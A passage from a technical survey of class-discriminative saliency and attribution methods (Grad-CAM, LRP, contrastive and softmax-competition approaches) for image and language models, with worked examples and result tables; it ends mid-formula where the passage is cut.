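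In one experiment, each image contained a patch for class $a$ and a patch for class $b$. A good map should switch from one patch to the other when the explained class changes. Khakzar and colleagues scored the overlap of the maps for the two classes within the patches, from 0 for a complete switch to 1 for identical maps. In another experiment, the image contained only the patch for class $a$, so the map for class $b$ should not highlight it. The score is the correlation, across images, between how strongly the two maps concentrate on the patch. Lower scores are better in both columns.

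| Method | Overlap with two patches | Correlation with one patch |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbations | 0.039 | 0.759 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.176 | 0.050 |
| IBA | 0.191 | 0.295 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.344 | 0.759 |
| Gradient | 0.469 | 0.684 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.469 | 0.845 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.555 | 0.979 |

Extremal perturbations searches for a small region that is enough to preserve the target score. IBA adds noise to the network's internal features and keeps the region that carries the information needed for the prediction. When the image contains a patch for each class, both methods find the right one. When it contains only one patch, both tend to mark it even when explaining the other class, though IBA does so less consistently. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that perturbation methods in general may select the only predictive feature in the image, even if it predicts a different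 class. An engineer who asked such a method for the evidence for fault 2 might get the evidence for fault 1 instead.

This failure differs from the convergence of positive LRP, because the extremal perturbations method separates the classes almost perfectly when the image contains evidence for each of them. But a map with a fixed total amount of credit cannot show that the image contains no evidence for a class.

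Guided backpropagation, in contrast, did better with two patches than its theory would suggest. Its score of 0.555 means its maps shifted partly with the class.

The optimisation ensures that removing the whole patch leaves the score of class $b$ unchanged, but changing a few of its pixels may still affect that score. A gradient measures the effect of such small changes, so a gradient map for class $b$ that marks the patch is not necessarily wrong about the network. Another limitation of the design is that the images are unlike any the network was trained on.

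The overlap also depends on the layer. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM with different weights, had an overlap of 0.469 when applied to the last stage of a ResNet and 0.977 at the first. Early layers detect edges and colours, which most classes share. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Relative Sectional Propagation* (Nam, Choi and Lee, 2020) reports a related effect in methods that propagate relevance through the whole network. Strongly activated units receive most of the relevance whichever class is explained, and low-level features that matter to another object also receive positive relevance.

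### Grad-CAM and shared channels

Grad-CAM did well in both Khakzar's and Nielsen's tests, but *CASE* reports that it often fails when the two classes are the network's top two candidates. The diagnostic in *CASE* takes the top-scoring 5% of pixels in each class's map and computes the share that the two maps have in common. A method passes if a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test shows that the median overlap is below 50%. This threshold is lenient, since two random selections of 5% of the pixels would share only about 5% of their pixels.

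For each network, Dane Williamson and two colleagues took a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and applied the diagnostic to those the network had classified correctly. They tested Grad-CAM and four related methods, which combine the same feature maps with different weights. They also tested their own method, CASE, which removes from the gradient whatever the explained class shares with the classes the network most often confuses with it.

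| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-201, last convolution | DenseNet-201, final normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fails | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| Ablation-CAM | fails | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| LayerCAM | passes | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| Grad-CAM++ | passes | fails | passes | passes | fails |
| Score-CAM | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
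| CASE | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

On the usual layers, the five older methods fail in 10 of 20 cases. In nine of these the p-value is 1, so the overlap was clearly above 50%, not just too close to call. The tenth, Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt, is borderline, with a p-value of 0.87. CASE passes in every case, as expected of a method built to remove what the classes share.

A likely reason is that Grad-CAM adds up feature maps (channels), and many channels respond to features that several classes share. Suppose a fur channel has the value 10 on both a dog and a cat, a snout channel has the value 1 on the dog, and a whisker channel has the value 1 on the cat. The weights for the fur, snout and whisker channels are 1, 2 and $-2$ for the dog logit, and 1, $-2$ and 2 for the cat logit.

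| Explained score | Value on the dog | Value on the cat |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 12 | 8 |
| Cat | 8 | 12 |
| Dog minus cat | 4 | $-4$ |

The map for "dog" marks both the dog and the cat because it mostly reflects fur, although the network tells the two animals apart by snout and whiskers alone. Fur raises the logits for "dog" and "cat" but not the logit for "minibus". The "dog" map would therefore differ greatly from the "minibus" map but little from the "cat" map. This would reconcile the conflicting results on Grad-CAM, because Khakzar and colleagues chose their classes at random, whereas the top two candidates for a photograph are usually similar.

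Grad-CAM thus highlights the fur partly because of the target score, and explaining a difference between logits removes the fur from the map. The same change helps guided backpropagation much less, since it would still recover the image.

*CASE* cites its DenseNet results as evidence for this account. All the methods passed when the map came from the last convolutional layer, but four of the five older methods failed when it came from the final normalisation layer, just before the classifier. The photographs and the network were the same, so the overlap cannot be a property of the classes alone. On average, fewer than 20 channels were active per class in the convolutional layer, compared with typically about 1,050 in the normalisation layer. *CASE* proposes that a few selective channels keep the classes distinct, while many shared ones make them harder to distinguish.

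The comparison is less informative than it appears. DenseNet passes the outputs of earlier layers forward and adds only a few new channels at each step. In DenseNet-201, the last convolution has 32 channels, so having up to 20 active is not especially sparse. The classifier receives 1,920 channels in total, so a map from the last convolution leaves out most of what the classifier uses. Such a map may separate the classes better but explain the prediction less completely.

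The abstract of *CASE* says that the insensitivity persists across datasets, but the evidence for failure comes from ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the paper shows results only for DenseNet, retrained with five random seeds, and all the methods passed.

### When two classes rest on the same pixels

A high overlap can also be correct. For example, a sensor might have a mean reading of 0 in normal operation, 4 under fault A and 8 under fault B, again with a noise variance of 1. The best logits are then $4x-8$ for fault A and $8x-32$ for fault B. If the other sensors carry no information about either fault, both maps should highlight only this sensor. The overlap is 100%, and even the difference between the logits, $4x-24$, depends on the same sensor. The value of the reading distinguishes the two faults, but a map of locations does not show that value.

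This often happens with photographs of similar animals. If the two most likely classes are both terriers, the face may support both, and its muzzle shape or fur colour may also distinguish them. Khakzar and colleagues point out that a network is not guaranteed to use different features for different classes on natural images, so they generated their own images. Gu and colleagues found that even their contrastive version of LRP produced similar maps for similar classes.

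This objection considerably weakens the *CASE* results, because the diagnostic always compares the two most likely classes and provides no standard for how much overlap is right. A method can also pass by discarding evidence that both classes share. But the objection cannot explain why positive LRP gives the same map for a zebra and an elephant in different parts of a photograph, or why a guided map stays the same when the layers that compute the class scores contain random numbers.

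## Explaining the difference between classes

When two classes share evidence, such as fur for dogs and cats, that evidence appears in the attribution maps of both logits and can hide the features that distinguish the classes. Contrastive attribution applies the same attribution method to a comparison between one logit and others, instead of to one logit alone. Contrastive methods differ in which logits they subtract and how they weight them.

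### Mean, maximum and weighted contrast

Let $R_i^c$ be the score of variable $i$ in the map for the logit of class $c$, and let $K$ be the number of classes. Wang and Wang compare three ways to subtract the other classes:

$$\text{mean: } R_i^c - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq c} R_i^j \qquad \text{maximum: } R_i^c - R_i^m \qquad \text{weighted: } R_i^c - \sum_{j\neq c}\alpha_j R_i^j$$

In the maximum contrast, $m$ is the class with the highest logit apart from $c$. The weighted contrast, which Wang and Wang propose, uses a softmax over the other classes:

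$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{S_j}}{\sum_{k\neq c} e^{S_k}} = \frac{P_j}{1-P_c}$$

For example, if the explained class has a probability of 70% and two others have 20% and 10%, the weights of those two are 2/3 and 1/3. The subtracted weights sum to one in each contrast, so any part common to all the logits cancels.

For gradients, the weighted contrast gives the same map as explaining the probability. To see this, take the derivative of the probability given earlier and collect the terms that belong to class $c$:

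$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c(1-P_c)\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{j\neq c}P_cP_j\frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x_i} = P_c(1-P_c)\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{j\neq c}\alpha_j\frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x_i}\Big)$$

The last bracket is the weighted contrast, and the factor in front of it is the same for every variable. The result also holds for input times gradient and for Grad-CAM without its final ReLU, because both are linear in the gradient. One backward pass from the probability therefore replaces a separate pass for each class.

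In the three-fault example, the classifier gives the reading $(4,3,0)$ a probability of 0.982 for fault 1 and 0.018 for fault 2. With a baseline of zero, the logit maps of normal operation and fault 3 are zero everywhere. The weighted contrast for fault 1 gives 98% of the weight to fault 2.

| Contrast | Map for fault 1 | Map for fault 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (single logit) | $(16,\ 0,\ 0)$ | $(0,\ 12,\ 0)$ |
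| Mean | $(16,\ -4,\ 0)$ | $(-5.3,\ 12,\ 0)$ |
| Maximum | $(16,\ -12,\ 0)$ | $(-16,\ 12,\ 0)$ |
| Weighted | $(16,\ -11.8,\ 0)$ | $(-16.0,\ 12,\ 0)$ |

Sensor 2 now counts against fault 1, because its raised reading suggests fault 2. The mean contrast understates this effect, because the scores of two of the three classes it subtracts do not depend on sensor 2. With a thousand classes, the mean contrast would give a single strong competing class a weight of only 1/999.

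The minus signs are essential. A display of absolute values would show the maximum contrast as $(16,12,0)$ for both faults. The reader would wrongly conclude that the method can't tell the faults apart, and that sensor 2 supports fault 1 three quarters as much as sensor 1 does. Setting negative scores to zero instead gives $(16,0,0)$ and $(0,12,0)$. These maps correctly show what supported each fault, but not what counted against it.

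The maximum contrast can also change abruptly. If sensor 2 rises from 1.9 to 2.1, the closest competitor of fault 1 changes from normal operation to fault 2, and the score of sensor 2 jumps from 0 to $-8.4$. The weighted contrast changes only from $-3.0$ to $-5.0$. In both contrasts, the foil depends on the model's output, so the maps for two alarms of the same fault may compare that fault with different foils.

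### Contrast in relevance propagation

The idea predates these formulas. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) assign a total credit of 1 to the output unit of the explained class and pass it down with a rule equivalent to positive LRP, which ignores negative weights. The resulting map for "elephant" also marks a zebra in the same photograph.

To remove the zebra, Zhang and colleagues add an imaginary "non-elephant" unit, whose weights are the elephant unit's with the signs reversed. They propagate both units' credit down one layer, subtract the non-elephant result from the elephant result, and pass the difference down the rest of the network. Finally, they set negative values to zero.

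The maps were tested with a pointing game, which counts a hit if the highest point of the map lies on an object of the requested class. The difficult images contained a small target and at least one object of another class. On these, the contrast raised accuracy with the network GoogLeNet from 60.4% to 72.3% for the PASCAL VOC photographs and from 37.1% to 48.3% for the more crowded COCO photographs.

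Reversing the signs of the weights helps only if the original method treats positive and negative weights differently. A map of absolute gradients stays the same when the signs change, so subtracting the reversed map from the original gives zero everywhere. For CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, the reversed map is the negative of the original, so the subtraction only doubles the map and its highest point stays in the same place.

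The "non-elephant" unit also doesn't use the output weights of other classes, so the method still explains a single logit, and its map depends on the part common to all logits. In the three-fault example at $(4,3,0)$, the original logits give fault 1 the map $(1,0,0)$. Adding $4x_2$ to every logit changes this map to $(0.57, 0.43, 0)$.

Gu and colleagues built contrastive LRP on the same idea. One version reverses the weights, as Zhang and colleagues do. The second starts with a relevance of $S_c$ at the explained class and $-S_c/(K-1)$ at each of the other $K-1$ classes. Both versions set negative scores to zero at the end. On the photographs of zebras and elephants, where ordinary LRP gave the same map for both animals, each contrastive map marked only the requested animal.

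The gains over LRP were larger on AlexNet than on VGG16. In the patch-covering test described earlier, the drop in the correct class's activation on AlexNet rose from 0.162 with LRP to 0.209 and 0.203 with the two contrastive versions. On VGG16 it rose from 0.371 to 0.384 and 0.391, still less than with guided backpropagation.

These results are consistent with the proof that positive LRP maps converge to the same pattern for every class, because subtraction can reveal a small difference that survived the convergence. In the earlier example with two units per layer, the maps of classes A and B are nearly identical after five layers. Subtracting them leaves about $(0.002, -0.002)$, which looks like a clear contrast once the display rescales it. However, subtraction can't restore information that the backward pass has lost.

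Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, object to the equal penalties in contrastive LRP. If a photograph shows a zebra and an elephant, the elephant should count for more in the zebra's explanation than the hundreds of classes that are absent. They therefore start the backward pass with the softmax derivatives:

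$$P_c(1-P_c)\ \text{for the explained class}, \qquad -P_cP_j\ \text{for every other class } j$$

These are the weights in the derivation above, but Iwana and colleagues use them directly as amounts of relevance, without multiplying them by the logits, which changes the proportions. In the three-fault example, their map is proportional to $(1, -0.98, 0)$ before they remove negative scores, and the weighted contrast to $(1, -0.74, 0)$. Wang and Wang consider this use of the softmax gradient insufficiently justified.

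Iwana and colleagues also designed a test that is harder to pass by marking the main object. They explained the second most likely class for 50,000 ImageNet photographs, covered a small patch at the highest point of each map, and recorded the change in that class's probability. Covering the patch chosen by ordinary LRP made the second class more likely, presumably because the patch lay on the main object. Covering the patch chosen by their own method lowered the probability more than covering those chosen by contrastive LRP or Guided Grad-CAM (a combination of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM), for every patch size. Their method did poorly when the object filled the picture or was a minor part of it, such as chocolate sauce on a dessert.

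### Contrast through gradients

Prabhushankar and colleagues obtained their map for "spoonbill rather than flamingo" by computing the training loss, cross-entropy, as if the foil $f$ (here, flamingo) were the correct label. They then used the gradient of this loss in place of the logit gradient in Grad-CAM. By the cross-entropy formula given earlier, the derivative of the loss is $P_f - 1$ with respect to the foil's logit and $P_j$ with respect to the logit of any other class $j$.

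When the network is almost certain of the predicted class $c$, these derivatives are close to 1 for $c$, $-1$ for the foil $f$ and 0 for the rest, which are the derivatives of $S_c - S_f$. When it is uncertain, other classes also affect the gradient. In the three-fault example, the gradient for fault 1 over normal operation is $(3.93, 0.07, 0)$ instead of $(4,0,0)$, because fault 2 has a small probability. Using the difference between the two logits would avoid this effect.

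Prabhushankar and colleagues also tried the predicted class as its own foil. The loss gradient then indicates what keeps the network from being fully certain. For the photograph of a bull mastiff and a cat, the map highlighted the cat.

Wang and Wang's evidence for the weighted contrast is more extensive. In the seabird photograph described earlier, blurring the negative regions of the logit map for either the albatross or the fulmar raised the fulmar's probability to about 0.95. Blurring the negative regions of each class's contrastive map instead made that class more likely.

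They repeated this kind of test on datasets of birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars. They kept either the positive or the negative regions of each map visible, blurred the rest of the image, and measured the explained class's share of the combined probability of the top two classes. With a good map, this share should rise when only the positive regions are visible and fall when only the negative regions are.

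In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the test on the bird photographs with their own code. The table shows the Grad-CAM results from both papers.

| Visible regions | Top class, logit map | Top class, contrastive map | Second class, logit map | Second class, contrastive map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, Wang and Wang | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.290 | 0.290 |
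| Positive, Wang and Wang | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.406 | 0.776 |
| Negative, Wang and Wang | 0.440 | 0.248 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Whole image, reproduction | 0.712 | 0.712 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Positive, reproduction | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Negative, reproduction | 0.428 | 0.271 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The difference between the two maps is clearest for the second class. Its share rose even when only the regions that the logit map marked as evidence against it were visible, whereas with the contrastive map the share rose and fell as expected. Eriksson and colleagues changed the same number of pixels for both maps, so the size of the regions does not explain the result.

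### What the reproduction changes

Eriksson and colleagues also reproduced the results of a larger experiment on ImageNet, in which Wang and Wang had shifted every pixel slightly in the direction of its score and recorded how nine networks responded. Shifts based on the maximum and weighted contrasts raised the probability of the target class and the accuracy, while shifts based on the single-logit and mean-contrast maps raised the logit. To reproduce this, Eriksson and colleagues had to correct an equation and use a pixel change three times the published size. Wang and Wang confirmed that they had used the larger change. Eriksson and colleagues also found that Wang and Wang had mislabelled the seabird. The labelling error does not affect the comparison of the maps, which uses only the network's own probabilities.

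Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce the look of the heatmaps. In their Grad-CAM maps of the logit, the negative areas were much larger than the positive ones, whereas Wang and Wang reported the opposite. Eriksson and colleagues suspect the two groups displayed the maps differently, but the original paper doesn't describe its procedure in enough detail to tell.

The main objection is that every experiment measures success by a change in probability, which favors a method that explains the probability over one that explains the logit. For the pixel-shifting test, this advantage follows from the mathematics. If no pixel may change by more than a tiny amount $\epsilon$, the largest increase in $P_c$ comes from moving each pixel in the direction of $\partial P_c/\partial x_i$, and the weighted contrast has the same sign as that derivative. The logit map would score higher just as predictably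 if the test measured the logit. The experiment therefore confirms that the two targets differ, but not that either gives a better explanation.

The blurring test is more informative because blurring is a large change, and a gradient may not predict its effect. Maps that explain the choice between the top two classes still score well on it, which is fair if the user is asking about that choice.

Wang and Wang's blurring test included only images on which the second class had a probability above 10%. Eriksson and colleagues ran the test on the remaining bird images, where the top class had an average share of 0.985. Keeping only the positive regions gave a share of 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the contrastive map. For the negative regions, the contrastive map kept a smaller advantage, at 0.351 compared with 0.442 for the logit map. When one class dominates, many unlikely classes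 share the subtracted weight, and their maps may largely cancel each other. In that case, a user who wants to know why the network rejected a particular class has to name that class.

Vision transformers were a harder case because they let each image patch draw information from all the others, so a position in a late layer need not correspond to the same place in the image. Grad-CAM depends on that correspondence, and most of its maps were meaningless with or without the contrast. Attention rollout, which traces the exchange of information between patches back to the input, worked better. For a plate whose likely classes were pad thai and rice, the maps marked noodles for one class and rice for the other, and the contrast added detail. For a plate with one dominant class, the contrast made little difference. These pictures were selected, so they show that the method can work on a transformer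 but not how often it does.

### Should the map resemble Grad-CAM?

Piland and colleagues use the same three kinds of contrast in DiffGradCAM but recommend the mean. Their smooth alternative to the maximum has the target score

$$S_c - \log\Big(\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq c}e^{S_j}\Big)$$

This is the log-odds of class $c$ plus a constant, so its gradient is exactly the weighted contrast. On ordinary ImageNet networks, the mean version's average squared difference from Grad-CAM was below 0.001, on maps scaled from 0 to 1. On DenseNet, the difference was 0.062 for the smooth version and 0.085 for the maximum version.

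Piland and colleagues count the mean contrast's similarity to Grad-CAM as a success, because they want a replacement for Grad-CAM that is harder to manipulate. Wang and Wang also found that the two look almost the same, but they consider this a weakness because the contrast hardly changes the explanation. If Grad-CAM's maps for two similar birds are too alike, the mean contrast will not separate them.

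Piland and colleagues also argue that with many classes the highest competing logit varies a lot between images, while the mean is stable. But the map depends on the gradient of the target score, not on the score's value, and the user may need to see that the competitor has changed. The mean version also did not always resist manipulation better than Grad-CAM. When they trained ConvNeXt to produce misleading maps, it changed slightly more than Grad-CAM (0.115 compared with 0.111), and the smooth version changed least (0.081).

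### A foil chosen by the user

If the user names the foil, the natural target score is the difference between two logits, which has a simple meaning:

$$S_c - S_f = \log\frac{P_c}{P_f}$$

No other class affects this ratio. So the explanation doesn't change if the model gives a third class a higher probability, and the user can ask about any pair of classes, including the correct class and a wrong prediction.

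*Finer-CAM* (2025) compares a class with a similar one by explaining $S_c - \gamma S_f$, where $S_c$ and $S_f$ are the scores of the two classes and $\gamma$ controls the strength of the comparison. It also reverses the comparison to find features of the similar class in the image, which Grad-CAM's final ReLU would otherwise hide. Unless $\gamma$ is 1, a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the part common to both scores remains in the difference.

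A heatmap still doesn't show which property of a region matters. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, therefore score visual concepts instead of pixels. They collect a network's internal activations on many image crops of one class and approximate them as combinations of ten recurring patterns, which serve as the concepts. They then apply integrated gradients to the difference between two logits, with the absence of all concepts as the baseline.

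For beagles and English foxhounds, which the network often confuses, the contrast changed how the concepts ranked in importance. One concept that mattered greatly for "beagle" in general hardly affected the choice between the two breeds. Another concept from the beagle images strongly favoured "foxhound".

Visser and colleagues tested such rankings on 202 pairs of ImageNet classes by removing the two highest-ranked concepts from the network's activations. This changed the difference between the logits more than removing random concepts did, and also more than removing the concepts ranked highest for the class alone, especially for concepts that favoured the foil. Because the concepts only approximate the activations, Visser and colleagues trust the order and signs of the scores more than their exact size.

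### Language models

A language model is a classifier with a very large number of classes, one for each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, it gives each class a logit. Most of those classes share some evidence. For example, after "Can you stop the dog from", the word "from" makes a verb ending in "-ing" likely, which supports "barking", "crying" and "walking" alike.

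In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) explained why GPT-2 predicts one word rather than another. They adapted three familiar methods by replacing one token's output with the difference between two tokens' outputs: the size of the gradient, gradient times input, and erasure, which removes one input token at a time. Ordinary maps often gave the most credit to the last word before the prediction, such as "from" in "Can you stop the dog from", which the model continued with "barking". When they explained "barking" rather than "crying", "dog" stood out. When they explained "barking" rather than "walking", the important word was "stop".

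One test checked the maps against known evidence, using pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical choice. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" calls for "themselves" rather than "herself". The contrastive maps of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo generally ranked such words higher than the ordinary maps did, and the ordinary maps did not always beat random scores. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the evidence and the predicted word, which fits the idea that nearby words mostly determine properties that many candidates share. However, the test assumes that the model relies on the word that grammatically determines the correct form.

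Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had given the higher probability. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses.

| Explanation shown | All examples | Examples where GPT-2 was wrong | Explanations rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 48.3 | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0 | 49.8 | 62.1 |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6 | 52.3 | 63.9 |
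| Erasure | 63.1 | 47.3 | 46.5 |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6 | 52.3 | 64.9 |

The contrast made the guesses about 1.5 percentage points more accurate, which Yin and Neubig report as statistically significant. When GPT-2 was wrong, the guesses remained close to chance. So the large increase in how often the students found erasure maps useful is a poor measure of how much the maps helped them.

With so many possible foils, it's hard to know which to try. Yin and Neubig explained common words against 10,000 foils each and grouped the foils whose maps were similar. For the target "he", one group contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers", which suggests that GPT-2 uses similar context to predict "he" over each of them. A user may therefore need only one foil from each group, such as one for gender and one for number.

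*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies the idea to the failures of large language models on realistic benchmarks. It explains the logit of an incorrect token minus that of a plausible alternative, using LRP to trace the difference back through all the layers to the input tokens. The subtraction is simple at the output, where each logit is the product of the model's final internal state $h$ and a vector $u_t$ belonging to token $t$:

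$$S_a - S_b = h\cdot(u_a - u_b)$$

Any part of $h$ that raises both tokens' logits equally cancels out before the backward pass begins. According to *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, this removes computation unrelated to the failure. That computation doesn't affect the choice between the two tokens, but it may have contributed to the error by making both of them likely.

### What the subtraction hides

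A feature that supports both classes equally does not appear in the contrastive map, even if the prediction depends on it. In the earlier example, a dog has 10 units of fur and 1 unit of snout, and the logits are 12 for "dog" and 8 for "cat". If "minibus" has a constant logit of 5, the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.98.

| | Fur | Snout |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the dog logit | 10 | 2 |
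| Maximum contrast (dog over cat) | 0 | 4 |
| Weighted contrast | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Probability of "dog" after removal | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Removing the fur affects the prediction far more than removing the snout, because without the fur the network predicts "minibus". The weighted contrast still gives the fur only about an eighth of the snout's score, because "cat" is the only close competitor for the original image and fur does not help distinguish the predicted class from a cat. A user who reads the map as a list of everything the prediction needs would therefore underestimate the fur, which is the most important feature.

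The same effect occurs in real maps. When Zhang and colleagues used their maps to draw a box around the main object in a photograph, making the maps contrastive increased the error rate from 38.7% to 57.0%, because the contrastive map usually marked only the most distinctive part of the object. Iwana and colleagues count it as a success that their method almost entirely removes the spider from the map for a photograph labelled "spider web". But the spider may have helped the network recognise the web, in which case the map hides a shortcut that an auditor would want to know about.

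Subtracting less keeps some of the shared evidence. With *Finer-CAM*'s formula and $\gamma = 0.5$, the fur would score 5 and the snout 3, but half of any common part would also remain. Visser and colleagues show the contributions to the two logits separately. The fur would then contribute $+10$ through the dog logit and $-10$ through the cat logit, so a reader could tell it apart from a feature with no effect. In their beagle example, several concepts had large effects on both breeds that partly cancelled.

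The shared feature, fur, can also reappear in the explanation if the method measures contributions along a path from a baseline that lacks it. Applying integrated gradients to the log-odds, starting from an image with neither fur nor snout, attributes 6.2 to the fur and 2.8 to the snout. The fur gets credit because the main competitor near the start of the path is "minibus", and fur is evidence against that class. The main competitor becomes "cat" near the end of the path, where only the snout matters.

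## Comparing the maps of several classes

One can explain each class separately and compare the finished maps, instead of explaining the difference between two class scores. For methods that are linear in the target score, such as input times gradient, subtracting one map from the other gives the same result as explaining the score difference. Other comparisons give different results. For example, letting the classes compete for each pixel keeps some features that subtraction would cancel, but makes it less clear what the resulting numbers measure.

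### Competition at each pixel

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, computed a map for every possible label and let the labels compete for each pixel, which removes the less relevant pixels from each map. Many existing maps did not change when layers of the network were randomised, and they wanted maps that did.

Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, use a softmax for the competition. An existing method first computes a map $H_c$ for each class $c$ in a comparison set $K$. At each pixel $i$, a softmax across these classes then gives every class a share:

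$$M_c(i) = \frac{e^{H_c(i)/t}}{\sum_{k\in K} e^{H_k(i)/t}}$$

Finally, a threshold removes the pixel from the map of any class whose share is not clearly above an equal split:

$$V_c(i) = \begin{cases} H_c(i)\,M_c(i) & \text{if } M_c(i) > \frac{1}{|K|} + \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $|K|$ is the number of classes in the comparison set. The first version of *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps* uses a temperature $t$ of 0.1 and a threshold $\tau$ of 0.01.

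Suppose a pixel scores 0.6 in the map for "dog", 0.5 in the map for "cat" and 0.1 in the map for "minibus". Dividing by 0.1 and exponentiating gives about 403, 148 and 3, so the shares are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. Only the dog share exceeds the cutoff of $1/3 + 0.01 = 0.343$, so the pixel gets $0.6 \times 0.73 = 0.44$ in the new dog map and zero in the other two. The table adds two more pixels and shows the results when "minibus" is left out of the comparison.

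| Scores for dog, cat and minibus | New dog score, all three classes compared | New dog score, only dog and cat compared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.65, 0.1 | 0.23 | 0 |

The pixel in the second row supports "dog" and "cat" equally, as fur might. Subtracting the cat map would remove it, but here it stays in both maps as long as the comparison includes a class that it doesn't support. Walter and colleagues consider this an advantage over subtracting maps. Even the pixel in the third row, which supports "cat" slightly more, stays in the dog map. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes in the comparison, the cutoff would be 0.011, so the same pixel could stay in the maps of as many as 90 classes.

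Walter and colleagues say that using logits as the target score is a main cause of unspecific maps. Their method removes only part of the problem, as the three-fault example shows. The table gives the maps for fault 1 at the reading $(4,3,0)$, with all four classes in the comparison.

| Added to every logit | Single-logit map | Share of fault 1 at each sensor | Map after competition |
|---|---|---|---|
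| Nothing | $(16,0,0)$ | $(1,\ 0,\ 0.25)$ | $(16,0,0)$ |
| $4x_2$ | $(16,12,0)$ | $(1,\ 0,\ 0.25)$ | $(16,0,0)$ |
| $-4x_1$ | $(0,0,0)$ | $(1,\ 0,\ 0.25)$ | $(0,0,0)$ |

The shares are the same in every row because a softmax across classes is unaffected by anything that all the maps have in common. In the second row, the competition therefore removes the false credit for sensor 2. But the last step multiplies the share by the original score, which still contains the common part. In the third row that score is zero, so the map is empty even though the softmax correctly assigned sensor 1 to fault 1. Unlike the weighted contrast, which gave sensor 2 a score of $-11.8$, none of the maps shows that the raised reading on sensor 2 counts against fault 1.

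### How much the competition helps

The ICML 2026 version of *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports improvements for 18 attribution methods on 7 network architectures. The gains reach a factor of two on benchmarks including the grid pointing game, which measures how much of a class's attribution falls on that class's image in a grid of images.

The first version tested five methods. On ResNet-50, the share of attribution in the right cell rose from 0.72 to 0.91 for Grad-CAM and from 0.35 to 0.89 for guided backpropagation. The second increase is surprising because guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map for every class. However, changing the class can still slightly brighten or dim whole regions of the map, and the softmax and threshold turn this slight difference into a nearly complete separation. A high score therefore means that the method finds the right cell, but not that the edges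 it draws there are the evidence for the class.

The grid test also helped the competition because the classes compared were the four in the grid. When Walter and colleagues compared the classes of the labelled objects in photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, the share of attribution on the right object rose by only 0.04 on average, and from 0.15 to 0.18 for Grad-CAM.

Another test started from a blurred image, restored the pixels in the order of their attribution, and recorded how quickly the network recovered its prediction. On ResNet-50 the competition raised the scores by 0.01 or 0.02. On a vision transformer some scores fell, such as from 0.58 to 0.52 for Guided Grad-CAM. The largest drop was on ConvNeXt, where an accuracy-based version of the score fell from 0.81 to 0.53 for the same method. Walter and colleagues explain that maps that mark the whole object score higher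 on this test, whereas theirs might mark only the handle of a cup. The threshold may also lower the scores, since it sets many pixels to zero and leaves no meaningful order for restoring them.

In a few selected images, the method separates the classes better than guided backpropagation does. One image contains a zebra and a bison, and the network gives "zebra" a probability of 1.00. Removing the pixels that guided backpropagation marked for "bison" lowered this to 0.00, so those pixels included the zebra. After the competition, removing the bison pixels left the probability of "zebra" at 0.97, and removing the zebra pixels lowered it to 0.01.

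### Which classes should compete?

Walter and colleagues propose three ways to choose the comparison set. Users can name the classes themselves, such as the subtypes of a disease. If they don't know which classes to name, they can use the most probable classes plus the least probable one, or only the single most probable and the least probable. The choice changes the map. A pixel on the fur disappears from the map when "dog" is compared with "cat", but keeps almost all its attribution when "dog" is compared only with "minibus". The second map shows what makes the object look like a dog at all, but little about why the network rejected "cat".

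Including the least probable class also adds an unrelated class to the set, which lets the maps keep features that similar classes share. If the set contained only similar breeds of dog, a pixel that supports all of them equally would get an equal share in each map and disappear from all of them.

*Contrast-CAT* (2025) contrasts a text-classifying transformer's internal activations for one text with its activations for reference texts. References from other classes gave the best maps, followed by random references and then references from the same class. This result mainly concerns the choice of baseline, because the method compares the input with other inputs rather than comparing the maps of different classes for the same input. The result fits the expectation that a comparison cannot isolate what is specific to a class if both sides belong to that class.

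### Removing a shared direction

CASE, the method of Williamson and colleagues that separated the top two classes on every network in their diagnostic, compares gradients before it makes the map. It takes the gradient $g_c$ of the explained class's logit with respect to the feature maps, and the mean gradient $\bar g$ of the classes that the network most often confuses with it. It then subtracts the part of $g_c$ that lies in the direction of $\bar g$:

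$$\tilde g_c = g_c - \lambda\,\bar g, \qquad \lambda = \frac{g_c\cdot\bar g}{\lVert\bar g\rVert^2}$$

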